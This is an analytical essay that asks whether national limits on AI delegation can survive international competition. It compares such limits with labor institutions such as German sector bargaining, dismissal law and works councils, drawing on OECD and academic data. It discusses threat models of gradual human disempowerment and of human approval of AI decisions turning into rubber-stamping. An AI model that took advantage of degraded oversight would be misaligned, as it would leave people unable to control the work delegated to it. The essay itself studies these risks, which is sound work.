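# Labor institutions under trade competition as a guide to national limits on AI delegation

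## The comparison and the terms it uses

Labor institutions are the durable rules and bodies that govern employment, such as dismissal law, sector-wide wage bargaining and works councils. Some countries, including Germany and Sweden, kept strong ones through decades of open trade with countries whose employers faced fewer constraints. Their experience is relevant to whether one country can limit AI delegation while its rivals set no such limit. AI delegation means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that people used to handle, with little or no human approval of each step.

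*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over those roles, people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system ever seizing power. In the paper's account, competition drives this process, because those who resist handing over control eventually lose their place to those who give in. A company that keeps strict human oversight will probably be at a serious disadvantage against companies that cede control to AI, and a country that relies on people for defense, economic development or regulation may fall behind in the same way.

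Kulveit and colleagues consider national rules as a remedy but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Every limit sacrifices something of value, and the more it sacrifices, the more a company stands to gain by delegating despite the law. Limits also work much less well if only some countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies may then be the ones whose people have the least say. So a national limit can fail in three ways: the government repeals it, firms evade it, or the country keeps it and loses influence. Anyone who offers labor protections as a counterexample has to address all three.

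*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If so, a restricted firm will first compete with foreign firms whose staff rely heavily on AI, rather than with firms that have no staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* claims that AI is changing work from Nairobi to New York, so no single jurisdiction can govern it alone. That is true of AI worldwide, but a country may still be able to govern its own workplaces.

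Repealing a limit is also a smaller event than the catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules and take the authority back. According to the paper, the existential danger is losing those means permanently. A country could delegate a great deal and still be able to reverse course. The labor comparison addresses only the narrower question of whether a limit can last while competitors go without it.

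### The same forecast, made about labor law

By about 2000, a very similar forecast about labor protections was common in the press and in academic work. Hall and Soskice (2001) describe and dispute it in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*. The forecast assumes that firms are basically alike everywhere and that their competitiveness depends on unit labor costs, meaning what a firm spends on labor for each unit it produces. It predicts that firms with expensive workers at home will move production to wherever labor is cheaper. Even the threat of moving will push governments to lower labor costs, cut taxes and deregulate. Trade unions and social democratic parties will resist, but capital can leave a country more easily than workers can, so power will shift toward business and countries will end up with much the same deregulated market.

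In this report, the convergence thesis is the claim that international competition pushes all countries toward the same, least restrictive institutions. Hall and Soskice call it a "convergence hypothesis" and note that an earlier generation of writers on industrialism also expected convergence but was more optimistic about it. The economists Im and McLaren describe the thesis, as applied to worker protections, as one version of the "race to the bottom" and a widespread idea among critics of globalization.

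Some researchers did not fully accept the forecast. Martin, in *What Does Globalization Have to Do With the Erosion of Welfare States?*, sorted the conflicting arguments into three answers (everything, nothing, something) and tentatively chose "something". Hall and Soskice observed that world trade had been growing for fifty years without forcing countries to converge, and that union membership had fallen far more in some countries than in others.

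### The argument in steps

This history supplies a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Labor protections were costly constraints on firms that faced international competition.
2. Many of them persisted anyway.
3. Limits on AI delegation are similar to labor protections in the respects that let those protections persist.
4. So limits on AI delegation can persist under international competition too.

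The conclusion is modest, since it allows for many failures and for countries that never try. It also rests on an analogy, and the main point of dispute is the claim of similarity in step 3. Historians and economists can check the first two steps against the record, but no country has yet kept a serious limit on AI delegation for thirty years. Both kinds of rule stop employers from doing what they would otherwise do, but that similarity is not enough, because taxes do this too. For the analogy to hold, whatever kept the labor protections in place must also apply to limits on AI delegation.

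A little bookkeeping makes the possible differences easier to see. The forgone gain is the output a country or firm gives up because a rule stops it from using labor or AI as it would otherwise. The offsetting benefit is output that the rule adds, for example through better skills or cooperation. The net cost is what remains:

net cost = forgone gain − offsetting benefit

Suppose a dismissal law lowers an economy's output by 3 units because workers move too slowly to growing firms, and raises it by 2 because workers who expect to stay learn their jobs better. The net loss is 1 unit, so a rival economy without the law gains an advantage of only 1 unit.

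A limit on AI delegation might bring no benefit. If a rule keeps a person in a job that a machine does better, and the person's presence improves nothing else, the country loses the entire gain it would have made by delegating the job.

That gain could also be larger than anything at stake in labor law and grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human expertise takes years of training and nobody can copy it directly, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing and run it without rest. A country can live with a rule that costs it a steady percent or two of output, but a rule whose cost rises with every new generation of AI would be harder to keep.

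Limits on AI delegation could also affect a country's military strength, whereas dismissal law has little direct effect on who wins a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will decide to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems, and that declining to do so may look irresponsible from a national security standpoint.

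Limits on AI delegation may also have weaker defenders. Workers could protect labor law partly because they could withhold work that employers needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose that leverage once employers have an AI alternative, and they expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to keep their citizens represented. If they are right, the defenders of a limit would grow weaker as the pressure on it increased, leaving them in a worse position than most unions faced under trade competition.

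### Two kinds of economy and three labor institutions

Hall and Soskice compare countries by how firms solve their coordination problems: setting pay, training staff, raising money, dealing with other firms and getting their own employees to cooperate. In a liberal market economy, firms coordinate mainly through markets and contracts. In a coordinated market economy, they also rely heavily on bargaining, associations and long-term ties. These two types are ends of a spectrum. Among the large countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, Hall and Soskice place six near the liberal end, including the United States and Britain, and ten near the coordinated end, including Germany, Japan and Sweden. Another six, including France and Italy, are in more ambiguous positions.

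The United States is the main example of a liberal market economy. Top managers there normally control the firm alone and have substantial freedom to hire and fire, and the law does not require them to set up a body that represents employees. Workers change jobs often, so they benefit from learning general skills that any employer can use.

In Germany, as Hall and Soskice described it around 2000, top managers rarely act alone because they need the agreement of a supervisory board that includes employee representatives and major shareholders. Investors who know a firm from the inside are willing to fund it through a downturn, which lets it keep its skilled workers. Employers' associations and unions jointly supervise an apprenticeship system.

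Three labor institutions matter most for the comparison. A works council is a body of elected employee representatives inside a company, and in Germany it has considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions. Works councils and employee seats on company boards together make up codetermination, the legal right of employees to take part in company decisions. Dismissal protection means laws and collective agreements that restrict how an employer may fire people, individually or in large groups. Under sector bargaining, a union and an employers' association settle wages for an entire industry, and the agreement binds the association's member firms. Because firms then pay about the same for the same level of skill, it is hard for them to hire away workers a competitor has trained.

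Hall and Soskice argue that such rules survive because many firms in coordinated economies draw a competitive advantage from them, and so have less reason to move abroad or press for deregulation. Firms also respond differently to shocks. When a rising currency made their exports more expensive, British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers, while German firms held their prices and accepted lower returns. Hall and Soskice therefore expected international competition to bring extensive deregulation in liberal market economies but only limited deregulation in coordinated ones.

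This explanation weakens the analogy it seems to support. If works councils and sector bargaining lasted because employers profited from them, they were less costly than step 1 of the argument claims, and their survival is little evidence that a rule with only costs would last. The same problem arises with the claim in IEP@BU's *For a Labor Day Against the Threat of Social Competitiveness* that no reliable evidence shows how far labor rights hamper innovation. That claim is a decent defense of labor rights, but the labor record would better support limits on AI if it included protections that survived despite a real net cost.

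### Three forms of limit

A country can limit AI delegation in several ways, and three of them cover most of what matters at work.

An **approval rule** requires a person to approve certain AI decisions. For example, a bank may let an AI system assess loan applications, but a loan officer must sign every refusal before the bank sends it.

A **reserved task** is one that only people may perform. For example, the law might let a school use AI to set exercises but allow only teachers to mark the final examinations.

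A **bargaining rule** obliges an employer to negotiate the introduction of AI with its employees. For example, a phone company that wants AI to answer customer calls would first have to agree with its works council on which calls the system takes and what happens to the staff who used to take them. Germany already has much of the legal basis for this. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes the bargaining rights of German worker representatives as very strong and presents Deutsche Telekom as a case where both sides gained. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti suggests that American policymakers, inspired by German works councils, could require companies to consult worker representatives before adopting AI systems. Consultation is a weaker duty than negotiation because the employer can go ahead without the workers'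 agreement.

Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, which is roughly an approval rule, and limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, which are roughly reserved tasks, as possible interventions. They list nothing like a bargaining rule. This omission is unfortunate because the three forms would probably fare differently under competition.

The loan officer can read the files if the bank gives her twenty refusals a day, but she will click through them if it gives her two thousand. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI labor at all, given its likely speed, scale and complexity. An approval rule can therefore remain in law for decades while the delegation it was meant to limit goes ahead, and a count of surviving laws would miss this.

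A task reserved for people leaves less room for that kind of erosion, though a tired teacher could still copy out marks that an AI system suggested. The drawback is that the country gives up the whole difference between what the AI system and the person can do at that task, and this loss grows as AI improves. How much foreign competition matters depends on the task, since a publisher can easily send its translations abroad but a country's pupils will not send their examinations abroad for cheaper marking.

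A bargaining rule does not set how much work is delegated to AI. Employees may agree to rapid adoption in return for pay or retraining, so the forgone gain could be small. This form of limit is also the closest to an existing labor institution, so the German record is most informative about it. But it guarantees the least, because a country could keep the rule for fifty years and still delegate nearly everything if employees accepted the terms each time, and there might then be no loan officers or examiners left.

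## Which labor institutions survived open trade

Step 2 of the argument is that many labor protections persisted under international competition. In 2001, Hall and Soskice predicted that liberal economies would deregulate much more than coordinated ones, and they believed the split was already visible. Britain, the United States, New Zealand, Canada and Australia had deregulated a great deal, while the coordinated economies of northern Europe and east Asia had deregulated much less.

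Their figures on union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, seem to support this. Between 1950–73 and 1985–92, average density fell from 29 to 15 percent in the United States and from 38 to 37 percent in Germany, but rose from 59 to 81 percent in Denmark. The average fell from 39 to 34 percent across four liberal economies and rose from 49 to 57 percent across ten coordinated ones.

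The rise in the coordinated average comes from five of its ten countries: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Density fell in Austria, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Their average went from about 42 percent to about 35, a somewhat larger drop than in the liberal economies. Japan's density fell from 34 to 25 percent. Canada, a liberal economy, rose slightly from 30 to 32.

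Most of the countries where density rose pay unemployment benefits in an unusual way, called the Ghent system. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* explains that institutions affiliated with unions administer the benefits in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and partly in Belgium. This gives workers a reason to join a union that has little to do with how their employer responds to foreign competition, so the membership figures are weaker evidence for a split response than the two averages suggest.

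Hall and Soskice's data on where wage bargaining takes place support them better. Their scale runs from 1, where each plant sets its own wages, through 2, where an industry does, to 4, where a central agreement carries sanctions. Between 1950–73 and 1985–92, the average fell from 2.8 to 2.5 in the coordinated economies and from 1.7 to 1.5 in the liberal ones. Bargaining became much less centralized in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, but no coordinated economy fell below the industry level. Britain, Canada and the United States ended at plant level. Australia, at 3.0, was the exception among the liberal economies.

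### The figures three decades later

Unions have weakened almost everywhere since then. The OECD reports that union density across its member countries fell from 30 percent in 1985 to 15 percent in 2023/24. Bargaining coverage, the share of employees whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement, fell from 47 to about 34 percent.

The table below extends Hall and Soskice's density series for six countries and adds coverage and dismissal protection. Most of the recent figures originate in the OECD's databases. The British and German density figures come via worker-participation.eu, a website on employee representation in Europe, and the American figure via *Trade Union Density Rate of Selected Countries*, from the Japanese labor research institute JILPT. The coverage figures come from Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage*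 for Germany and Belgium, Wikiwand's *Collective agreement coverage* for Sweden and the United States, and worker-participation.eu for Britain and Denmark. The last column gives each country's rank on the OECD's dismissal index, as charted in *It is easier to fire and hire workers in the US* (2024) by Apollo Academy, part of an investment firm. The chart orders 40 countries from the strictest rules to the loosest.

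| Country | Union density 1950–73 (%) | Union density 1985–92 (%) | Latest union density (%) | Latest bargaining coverage (%) | Strictness of dismissal rules (1 = strictest of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 | 15 | 9.9 | 12 (2020) | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 41 | 22.0 | 40 (2022) | 33 |
| Germany | 38 | 37 | 14.1 | 49 (2024) | 21 |
| Belgium | 48 | 69 | near or above 50 | 100 (2024) | 7 |
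| Denmark | 59 | 81 | above 60 | about 70 or more | 31 |
| Sweden | 71 | 95 | above 60 | 88 (2018) | 11 |

The older and newer density figures come from different series, so only large changes between them are meaningful. The apparent 13-point rise in British bargaining coverage, from 26.9 percent in 2019 to 39.6 percent in 2022, reflects a change of source. The 2019 figure is from the OECD database, and the 2022 figure is from a source that the national statistics office considers more reliable.

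Much of the pattern Hall and Soskice described in 2001 has persisted in collective bargaining coverage. The OECD finds that coverage fell steeply in Britain, New Zealand and Australia but stayed relatively stable in most European countries outside the formerly communist ones, except Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. France, which Hall and Soskice did not place firmly in either of their two groups, has 98 percent coverage, although only about one employee in ten belongs to a union.

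The pattern did not hold elsewhere. Germany now has a smaller share of employees in unions than Britain. Union density has fallen a long way even in Sweden, partly because private insurance funds now offer unemployment cover without union membership, a change with no obvious link to trade. Japan fits neither pattern neatly. OECD's *Collective bargaining* puts its bargaining coverage below 20 percent in 2018, similar to the United States, yet Cazes, Garnero and colleagues still count it among the countries where employers and unions coordinate wages strongly.

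Dismissal protection does not follow the division between the two kinds of economy. Denmark, Austria and Switzerland are all coordinated economies, but Denmark ranks just above Britain, and the other two rank below Britain, with Switzerland next to last. Small differences in rank mean little because the index turns mostly qualitative information into numbers, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain a gap of thirty places.

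These rules have nevertheless lasted fairly well. In the 1990s, according to OECD's *Employment protection and labour market performance*, governments mostly left protections for permanent employees unchanged and loosened the rules on temporary work. After the financial crisis, several countries, including Greece and Portugal, made dismissal easier. OECD's *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* counts twelve member countries that changed their rules for permanent employees between 2013 and 2019, and more of them relaxed the rules than tightened them. Large differences between countries remained in 2019. A Dutch employer needed prior authorization from the public employment service or a court to dismiss someone, while in most American states an employer did not have to give a reason.

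Dismissal law is also the most promising candidate for a protection that survived despite a net cost, since the same OECD chapter links overly strict rules to weaker productivity growth. Sector bargaining could have lasted because employers profited from it, but that explanation fits dismissal law less obviously.

### How German bargaining shrank without a repeal

Germany was the main example of a coordinated market economy, so its record is an important test of the 2001 prediction. Using a German research institute's annual survey of establishments, Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025) calculate that the share of employees working under an industry agreement fell from 67 percent in 1996 to 41 percent in 2024. Coverage is higher when agreements between a union and a single firm are included, but it still fell from 68 percent in 2000 to 49 percent in 2023, according to *Collective Bargaining in Germany*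 (Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger, 2026).

Sector bargaining shrank even though no parliament abolished it. Between 2000 and 2023, the share of establishments with an agreement fell from 44 to 24 percent, and smaller firms left in especially large numbers. An industry agreement normally binds only members of the employers' association, so a firm can avoid future agreements by leaving the association or never joining. To keep firms from leaving altogether, some associations introduced a type of membership that doesn't require them to follow the agreement. The government can extend an agreement to an entire industry, but does so less often than the Dutch or Swiss governments.

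The agreements also became looser for the firms that stayed. Around 2000, when unemployment was high, unions accepted opening clauses, which let a firm in difficulty depart from the agreed wages or hours, usually to avoid layoffs. Works councils typically had to approve the changes, so employees kept some influence, but the industry agreement no longer fixed the terms for every member firm.

Bellmann and colleagues argue that the formal figures overstate the decline. About half of the establishments without an agreement say they align their wages with their industry's agreement. Counting these establishments as covered raises the share of employees covered from 42 percent under industry agreements alone to 68 percent, and from 35 to 60 percent in the private sector. This shows that the agreements still influence pay well beyond the firms that sign up to them.

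But a firm that follows an agreement voluntarily can ignore the next wage increase or apply only the parts it likes. Such firms pay more than comparable firms with no tie to an agreement and less than firms with a binding one. The arrangement therefore has some value for workers, but it is weak evidence that a constraint on employers survived, because these firms can stop complying at will.

Even where a collective agreement applies in Germany, its legal basis is often weak, because most coverage depends on employers giving the agreed terms to people who never joined the union. Bach (2026), in *Zwischen Tarifgeltung, Tarifbindung und Tarifautonomie*, estimates that in 2023 only 11.4 percent of German employees had an agreement that bound them and their employer in the strict legal sense, which requires the employee to belong to the union. For another 38.2 percent, the agreement applied through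 a clause in their employment contract or a government extension.

Works council coverage has also declined. *Hartnäckige weiße Flecken* (Böckler Impuls, 2025), drawing on Hohendanner and Kohaut's data, reports that the share of employees with a works council in private establishments with at least five employees fell by 13 percentage points after 1996, to 37 percent. About 42 percent of employees have neither a collective agreement nor any elected representation at work.

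The decline in German collective bargaining coverage may have paused. The Federal Statistical Office put coverage at 49 percent in 2025, unchanged from previous years, according to the employers' campaign group INSM in *Tarifbindung 2025 unverändert bei 49 Prozent*. Coverage is still far higher than in the United States, but it has fallen by about a quarter in twenty-odd years, so Germany has kept a distinctive institution in a reduced form.

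### Did the rules survive, or only their names?

Hall and Soskice argued that the institutions of a coordinated economy support one another and so resist change. In *Varieties of Capitalism*, a review of their book and two others, Howell (2003) replied that this mutual support also means a change in one institution can weaken the others. If international investors stop giving German firms patient funding, for example, managers will reconsider the rights their employees enjoy. He also thought change would run only from coordination to liberalization, because bargained coordination takes decades of conflict to build and liberal economies have no easy way to develop it.

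Howell and Lucio Baccaro later developed this into a broader case against the 2001 picture. *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation* (2017) follows industrial relations in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden from the 1970s and finds that employers in all five countries gained discretion over pay, the organization of work, and hiring and firing. In some countries governments dismantled the old institutions, and in others the institutions kept their form while employers gained the same freedom within them. If Baccaro and Howell are right, we can learn little from a list of surviving institutions about whether constraints on employers survived.

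Hall, writing with Kathleen Thelen in 2009, accepted that institutions can change a great deal without being formally abolished. Governments may openly reform a rule, but firms may also defect from it or reinterpret it to permit what it once ruled out. German firms that left their employers' associations clearly defected. Opening clauses are harder to classify because unions agreed to them, but they too loosened the terms of an agreement while leaving it formally in place.

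Thelen's *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity* (2014) agrees that the rich economies have liberalized but argues that they are not converging on one model. In her account, the United States deregulated and left workers to bear the risk. Germany kept strong protections for core workers, especially in manufacturing, while a growing number of other workers had weak ones. Denmark let employers dismiss people fairly easily and spent heavily on income support and retraining. This helps explain why the table shows Denmark with both loose dismissal rules and very high union membership.

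German wage data also fit Thelen's account, though they support the gap it describes between protected and less protected workers better than the stability of the protected group. According to Bellmann and colleagues, collective agreements covered 34 percent of full-time workers in the lowest-paid tenth in 2021 and 62 percent of those just above the middle. In 2010 the figures were 41 and 72 percent, so coverage fell in the better-protected group too.

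Baccaro and Howell make the stronger case about the direction of change, since the figures show very little sign of bargaining placing new constraints on employers. Their account is less helpful on how much constraint remains. Employers in Belgium and Texas may both have more discretion than their predecessors did in 1975, but the Belgian employer still negotiates under an agreement that covers everybody, and workers would notice the difference.

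Some countries have also strengthened their labor rules. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, partly because collective agreements no longer covered enough low-paid workers. Australia passed a law in 2022 meant to increase the number and scope of collective agreements. An EU directive of the same year requires member states where collective bargaining covers less than 80 percent of workers to draw up plans for raising that share. Romania changed its bargaining law in 2023, and coverage rose from below 30 percent in earlier figures to 42.6 percent in 2024, though one figure so soon after a new law is weak evidence of a lasting change. These cases qualify Howell's claim but don't refute it. Legislators can impose a wage floor quickly, but they cannot create the unions and employers' associations that negotiate wages well above it.

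### How much of the erosion came from trade

A fall in coverage counts against step 2 only if competition contributed to it. The cleanest estimate comes from Baumgarten and Lehwald (2019), who compared German manufacturing industries with different exposure to the surge in imports from China and eastern Europe. Greater exposure made plants more likely to leave their industry agreement. According to Bellmann and colleagues' summary of the study, this effect accounts for about one-fifth of the fall in manufacturing coverage between 1996 and 2008.

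Trade accounts for a fifth of the decline, which is enough to show that it can weaken a labor institution, even in Germany, where firms supposedly had the most reason to keep it. Other causes account for the rest. Trade's direct share is probably smaller in the German economy as a whole, because businesses such as hairdressers and care homes don't compete with imports.

The one-fifth estimate comes from comparing industries, however, so it captures only the effect of greater exposure to imports. If the threat of moving production abroad made every union more cautious, including those in industries with few imports, the comparison would not show that effect. The full effect of openness could therefore be larger than one-fifth.

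Competition for foreign investment can also put pressure on labor standards, and two studies from 2013 tested for this across countries. Davies and Vadlamannati used a panel of more than a hundred countries from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and found that weaker standards in countries competing for the same investment lowered a country's own. The effect showed up more in enforcement than in written law, so a law that remains on the books does not prove that the protection survived.

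Olney found that OECD countries attracted more foreign investment when they loosened employment protection, especially the types of investment that can relocate most easily. He also found that governments undercut one another's rules. Because OECD countries are mostly rich, the finding is more relevant to rich countries than a result driven by poor ones would be.

Both studies support the convergence thesis about the direction of change, but neither shows that countries end up in the same place. Competition is also hard to distinguish from imitation in such data. Governments that cut protections in the same decade may be chasing the same investors, following the same economic advice, or responding to the same recession. Both studies use statistical methods meant to separate these explanations, but the methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check. If countries had been undercutting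 each other since the 1980s without much resistance, it would be odd to find the Netherlands third on the dismissal index and the United States last.

Erosion also has other causes, but their effects are hard to measure. Jobs have moved from manufacturing to private services, where German coverage is low in most branches. But the OECD work that Bellmann and colleagues cite attributes only a modest share of falling union membership to changes in the makeup of the workforce, such as shorter job tenure and more temporary contracts. The effect of technology is even harder to isolate, because the factories that faced the most new imports were often automating at the same time.

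Domestic politics produced the most abrupt falls. Britain and New Zealand passed reforms in the 1980s and 1990s that curbed sector bargaining. Greece rewrote its bargaining system after the financial crisis, and coverage collapsed to 13 percent by 2017. The end of central planning reduced union membership in central and eastern Europe. Trade may still have been a deeper cause, since Hall and Soskice expected businesses in liberal economies to respond to foreign competition by lobbying for deregulation. But Britain and Belgium both had open trade, and only Britain curbed sector bargaining in this way.

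### The version of step 2 that holds up

In the countries that kept high bargaining coverage, it was difficult for a single firm to leave its agreement. In France and Portugal the government extends agreements to firms that never signed them, and in Austria every firm must belong to an employers' organization. Denmark and Sweden do not extend agreements, but their unions organize so many workers that employers have trouble avoiding them. The OECD finds that coverage is high and stable only in countries where agreements span many employers, sometimes with the help of government extensions. By contrast, a great many German firms left their agreements, which they could do quietly while keeping whatever parts suited them.

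Bargaining can be weak even where coverage is high. The OECD warns that high coverage can conceal weak unions or expired agreements whose terms still formally apply, and French industry agreements often set only minimum terms. But an agreement that binds nearly every employer to a minimum is still a constraint, and these countries kept such agreements while trading freely with others that had nothing similar.

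The claim that "many labor protections persisted" is too loose. Union membership mostly declined, and where it stayed high, the Ghent system usually helped. Sector bargaining persisted in several rich countries, mainly where individual firms could not opt out. Dismissal protection stayed strict in a number of them through about forty years of open trade, though the rules tended to loosen and employers could partly avoid them by using temporary contracts. Step 2 is true if it means that international competition did not force rich countries to adopt the least restrictive rules within that time. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the protections survived intact, and it gives little reason to expect rules to last when firms can opt out individually.

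## How trade competition acts on a costly national rule

A German firm can escape the industry agreement without relocating by leaving its employers' association. Where firms cannot opt out at home, foreign competition can only put pressure on the rule in other ways. Firms may lose sales or relocate, investors may put less money into the country, the tax base may shrink, and the government may imitate countries that have grown richer without the rule.

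### Lost sales

Suppose a country passes a dismissal law that makes furniture 3 percent more expensive to produce. Foreign furniture makers face no such law, so the world price does not change and domestic producers bear the whole cost. If many countries passed the law together, the price would rise and customers would pay part of the cost. Krugman (1997), in *What Should Trade Negotiators Negotiate About?*, argues that a law that prevents more harm than it costs is worth having whether or not other countries follow. But he concludes that a country may fail to pass it alone, because its producers would bear the whole cost and trade politics gives producers more weight than consumers.

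Costly national rules will force some furniture makers to close, but a country with many such rules will not go out of business. In *Competitiveness*, Krugman (1994) blames much bad policy on thinking of countries as large companies. A company closes if it cannot pay its workers, suppliers and lenders, but a country has no equivalent bottom line. A trade deficit cannot end a state the way military defeat can.

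A country with costly rules adjusts through prices. Suppose its rules lower productivity by a tenth in every industry. At the old wages and exchange rate, all its exports are too expensive, so foreigners buy less and its currency loses value until the exports sell again. Its people end up roughly a tenth poorer, but they still have work and still trade. They export much the same goods, because trade follows comparative advantage: a country exports what it makes relatively well, even if another country makes everything better. If the rules lower productivity more in furniture than in cheese, the furniture industry shrinks and the dairies expand. A country in the euro area has no currency of its own to devalue, so its wages must adjust instead, which is usually slower and more painful.

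Krugman checked whether trade had made Americans poorer than their own productivity would explain. He compared the growth of output per hour with the growth of what that output could buy, valuing exports at import prices. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and its purchasing power by 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, the rates were 0.73 and 0.65 percent, and weaker productivity growth at home accounted for 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth. He reports similar results for Japan and the European Community. These figures are old, and American exports were then only about 10 percent of the economy's value added. They are good evidence that foreign competition held back living standards only slightly in that period, but weaker evidence about a small trading country that falls far behind its neighbors.

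The American policy institute ITIF (2011) called Krugman's view misguided and warned that a nation which denies being in a race may find itself with ten million lost manufacturing jobs, 10 percent unemployment and a horrible trade balance. Much of the unemployment at that time followed a financial crisis, so it is poor evidence that the country had lost a race. The warning makes more sense for particular places. A town that depended on making furniture can stay poor for decades while the national figures look fine, and its voters may turn against the rule.

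Customers could prevent some lost sales by paying more. Freeman (1998), in *What Role for Labor Standards in the Global Economy?*, cites a poll in which 84 percent of Americans said they would pay an extra dollar for a $20 garment from a legitimate shop. He concedes that people may not shop the way they answer surveys. Shoppers also cannot see how a shirt was made, so somebody independent has to check. If shoppers did pay that extra 5 percent, it would cover the cost of the furniture law but not of a rule that doubled production costs.

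### Firms that move and investment that goes elsewhere

The furniture maker could save its 3 percent by moving abroad, but it would first have to build a factory and train new staff, and it would lose any advantages of its old location. Hall and Soskice think these advantages are often large in coordinated economies. They expect firms from liberal economies to leave more quickly in search of cheap labor, because the market arrangements those firms rely on exist in most countries.

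Firms can also move only some of their activities. Hall and Soskice call this institutional arbitrage and give examples from around 2000: Nissan put design facilities in California, German drug companies opened laboratories in the United States, and General Motors kept an engine plant in Düsseldorf rather than Spain. Such moves may reinforce national differences, because a firm that came for the local institutions has a reason to defend them. The examples are plausible, but they don't show how many firms stayed in Germany for its institutions and how many stayed because moving was inconvenient.

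The distinction hardly matters to whether a costly rule survives. A firm may stay in a country for the apprentices and put up with a dismissal law it dislikes. The law then survives even though it costs the firm more than it returns, because other institutions keep the firm there.

A country can also lose capital without any firm leaving, if firms build their next factories elsewhere. Krugman's 1997 article reviews a model of this by John Wilson. Because governments tax capital, a new factory is worth more to the country than to its owner, and the country attracts fewer factories than it would like. Its government therefore hesitates to pass a law that lowers returns on capital further. If every country passed the law, capital could not avoid it by moving. Wilson also showed that governments may instead regulate too strictly when new plants bring pollution, much as towns do when each refuses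 to host a facility that the public needs somewhere.

The evidence on whether costly national rules drive investment away is mixed. Arik Levinson's survey found little sign that differences in environmental standards affected where capital went, but Olney later found that OECD countries attracted more foreign investment when they loosened employment protection. They could both be right if dismissal laws cost firms more than the environmental standards of the time did.

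Governments may also have reasons to keep a costly rule despite foreign competition. In a model by Im and McLaren (2021), stronger bargaining rights raise workers' income but drive some multinationals to other countries. When transport and transaction costs fall and multinationals shift more of their production to host countries, governments choose the same bargaining rights as before. This is because the added production increases both the income workers can bargain for and the business the country can lose.

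Pressure from foreign shareholders can have unexpected effects. Hall and Soskice accept that large German companies must earn the returns that investors in world financial markets demand. But they report that this pressure led many companies to work more closely with their works councils, because they needed their employees' cooperation even more.

### Taxes and imitation

A departing firm takes taxable profits and wages with it. The government must then raise taxes on those who remain or spend less, and either may lead another firm to leave. Taxes on land and consumption slow this process, because land can't move and most people shop near home.

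With AI, the tax channel could partly run in reverse. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that labor taxes are governments' largest source of revenue and that automation erodes them. Multinationals can also shift profits to low-tax countries by transferring ownership of their digital assets. A country that kept more people in work might therefore preserve its tax base longer than a rival that automated, although it would be taxing a smaller economy.

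Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use, collected at the point of sale so that a company could not avoid it by moving its servers. The surcharge would do little for a domestic manufacturer competing with imports made using AI, because it covers final consumption and exempts AI services sold between businesses.

A country can abandon a costly rule even if no firm leaves, because voters and ministers see that a neighboring country has grown richer, credit its looser laws and copy them. Hall (2015), in a survey article called *Varieties of Capitalism*, gives a reason not to copy, taken from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo: the best way to survive intense competition is often to make use of one's differences. Copying a single institution can also damage others. Hall cites research by Michel Goyer, who found German firms more reluctant than French ones to open themselves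 to hostile takeovers, because takeovers might disrupt labor relations that benefited them.

A country may also be able to import what its rivals' institutions produce without adopting those institutions. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier argued in 2012 that growth in "cuddly" coordinated economies depends on technology invented in "ruthless" liberal ones. Hall notes that other economists dispute this because, by different measures, the Nordic countries also produce radical innovations. If the claim is even partly right, a country that limits AI delegation alone could still benefit from delegation elsewhere. For example, its hospitals could buy a drug that a foreign company's AI systems discovered. But the country would not get the savings from delegating its own hospitals' work, and the argument fails if every country waits for others to invent.

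### Who pays for the rule

Employers pay the cost of a labor rule at first, but workers often end up bearing it through lower wages. Lawrence Summers explained in 1989 why this can keep a mandate cheap for the economy as a whole. If workers value a benefit at what it costs to provide, they will accept a wage that is lower by that amount. The employer is then no worse off and has no reason to hire fewer people or move abroad.

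Gruber (1994), in *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, tested the idea on American laws of the 1970s that made health insurance cover childbirth as fully as comparable illnesses. The extra cover cost about 1 to 5 percent of the affected workers' wages. Gruber compared married women of childbearing age in states that passed such laws with other workers in those states and with similar women in states without them. The women's relative wages fell by roughly the full cost of the cover, and the amount they worked barely changed.

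These women received something they valued, but not every rule gives every worker that. A rule that requires a loan officer to sign each refusal protects the applicants but gives her no reason to accept lower pay. She might accept it if the law reserved the whole task for people, because the law would then also protect her job. Gruber lists other obstacles to lower pay, such as equal-pay laws, workplace norms about relative pay, and minimum wages.

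A costly labor rule does more damage where wages cannot fall. Many French labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimate that these laws act like a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They estimate that the laws cost 3.4 percent of GDP with wages as rigid as France's, but would cost only 1.3 percent if wages were flexible. These estimates use data from 1995 to 2007, when France traded freely, and depend on a model of how firms would grow without the threshold. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers found that workers were the main losers whether or not wages could adjust.

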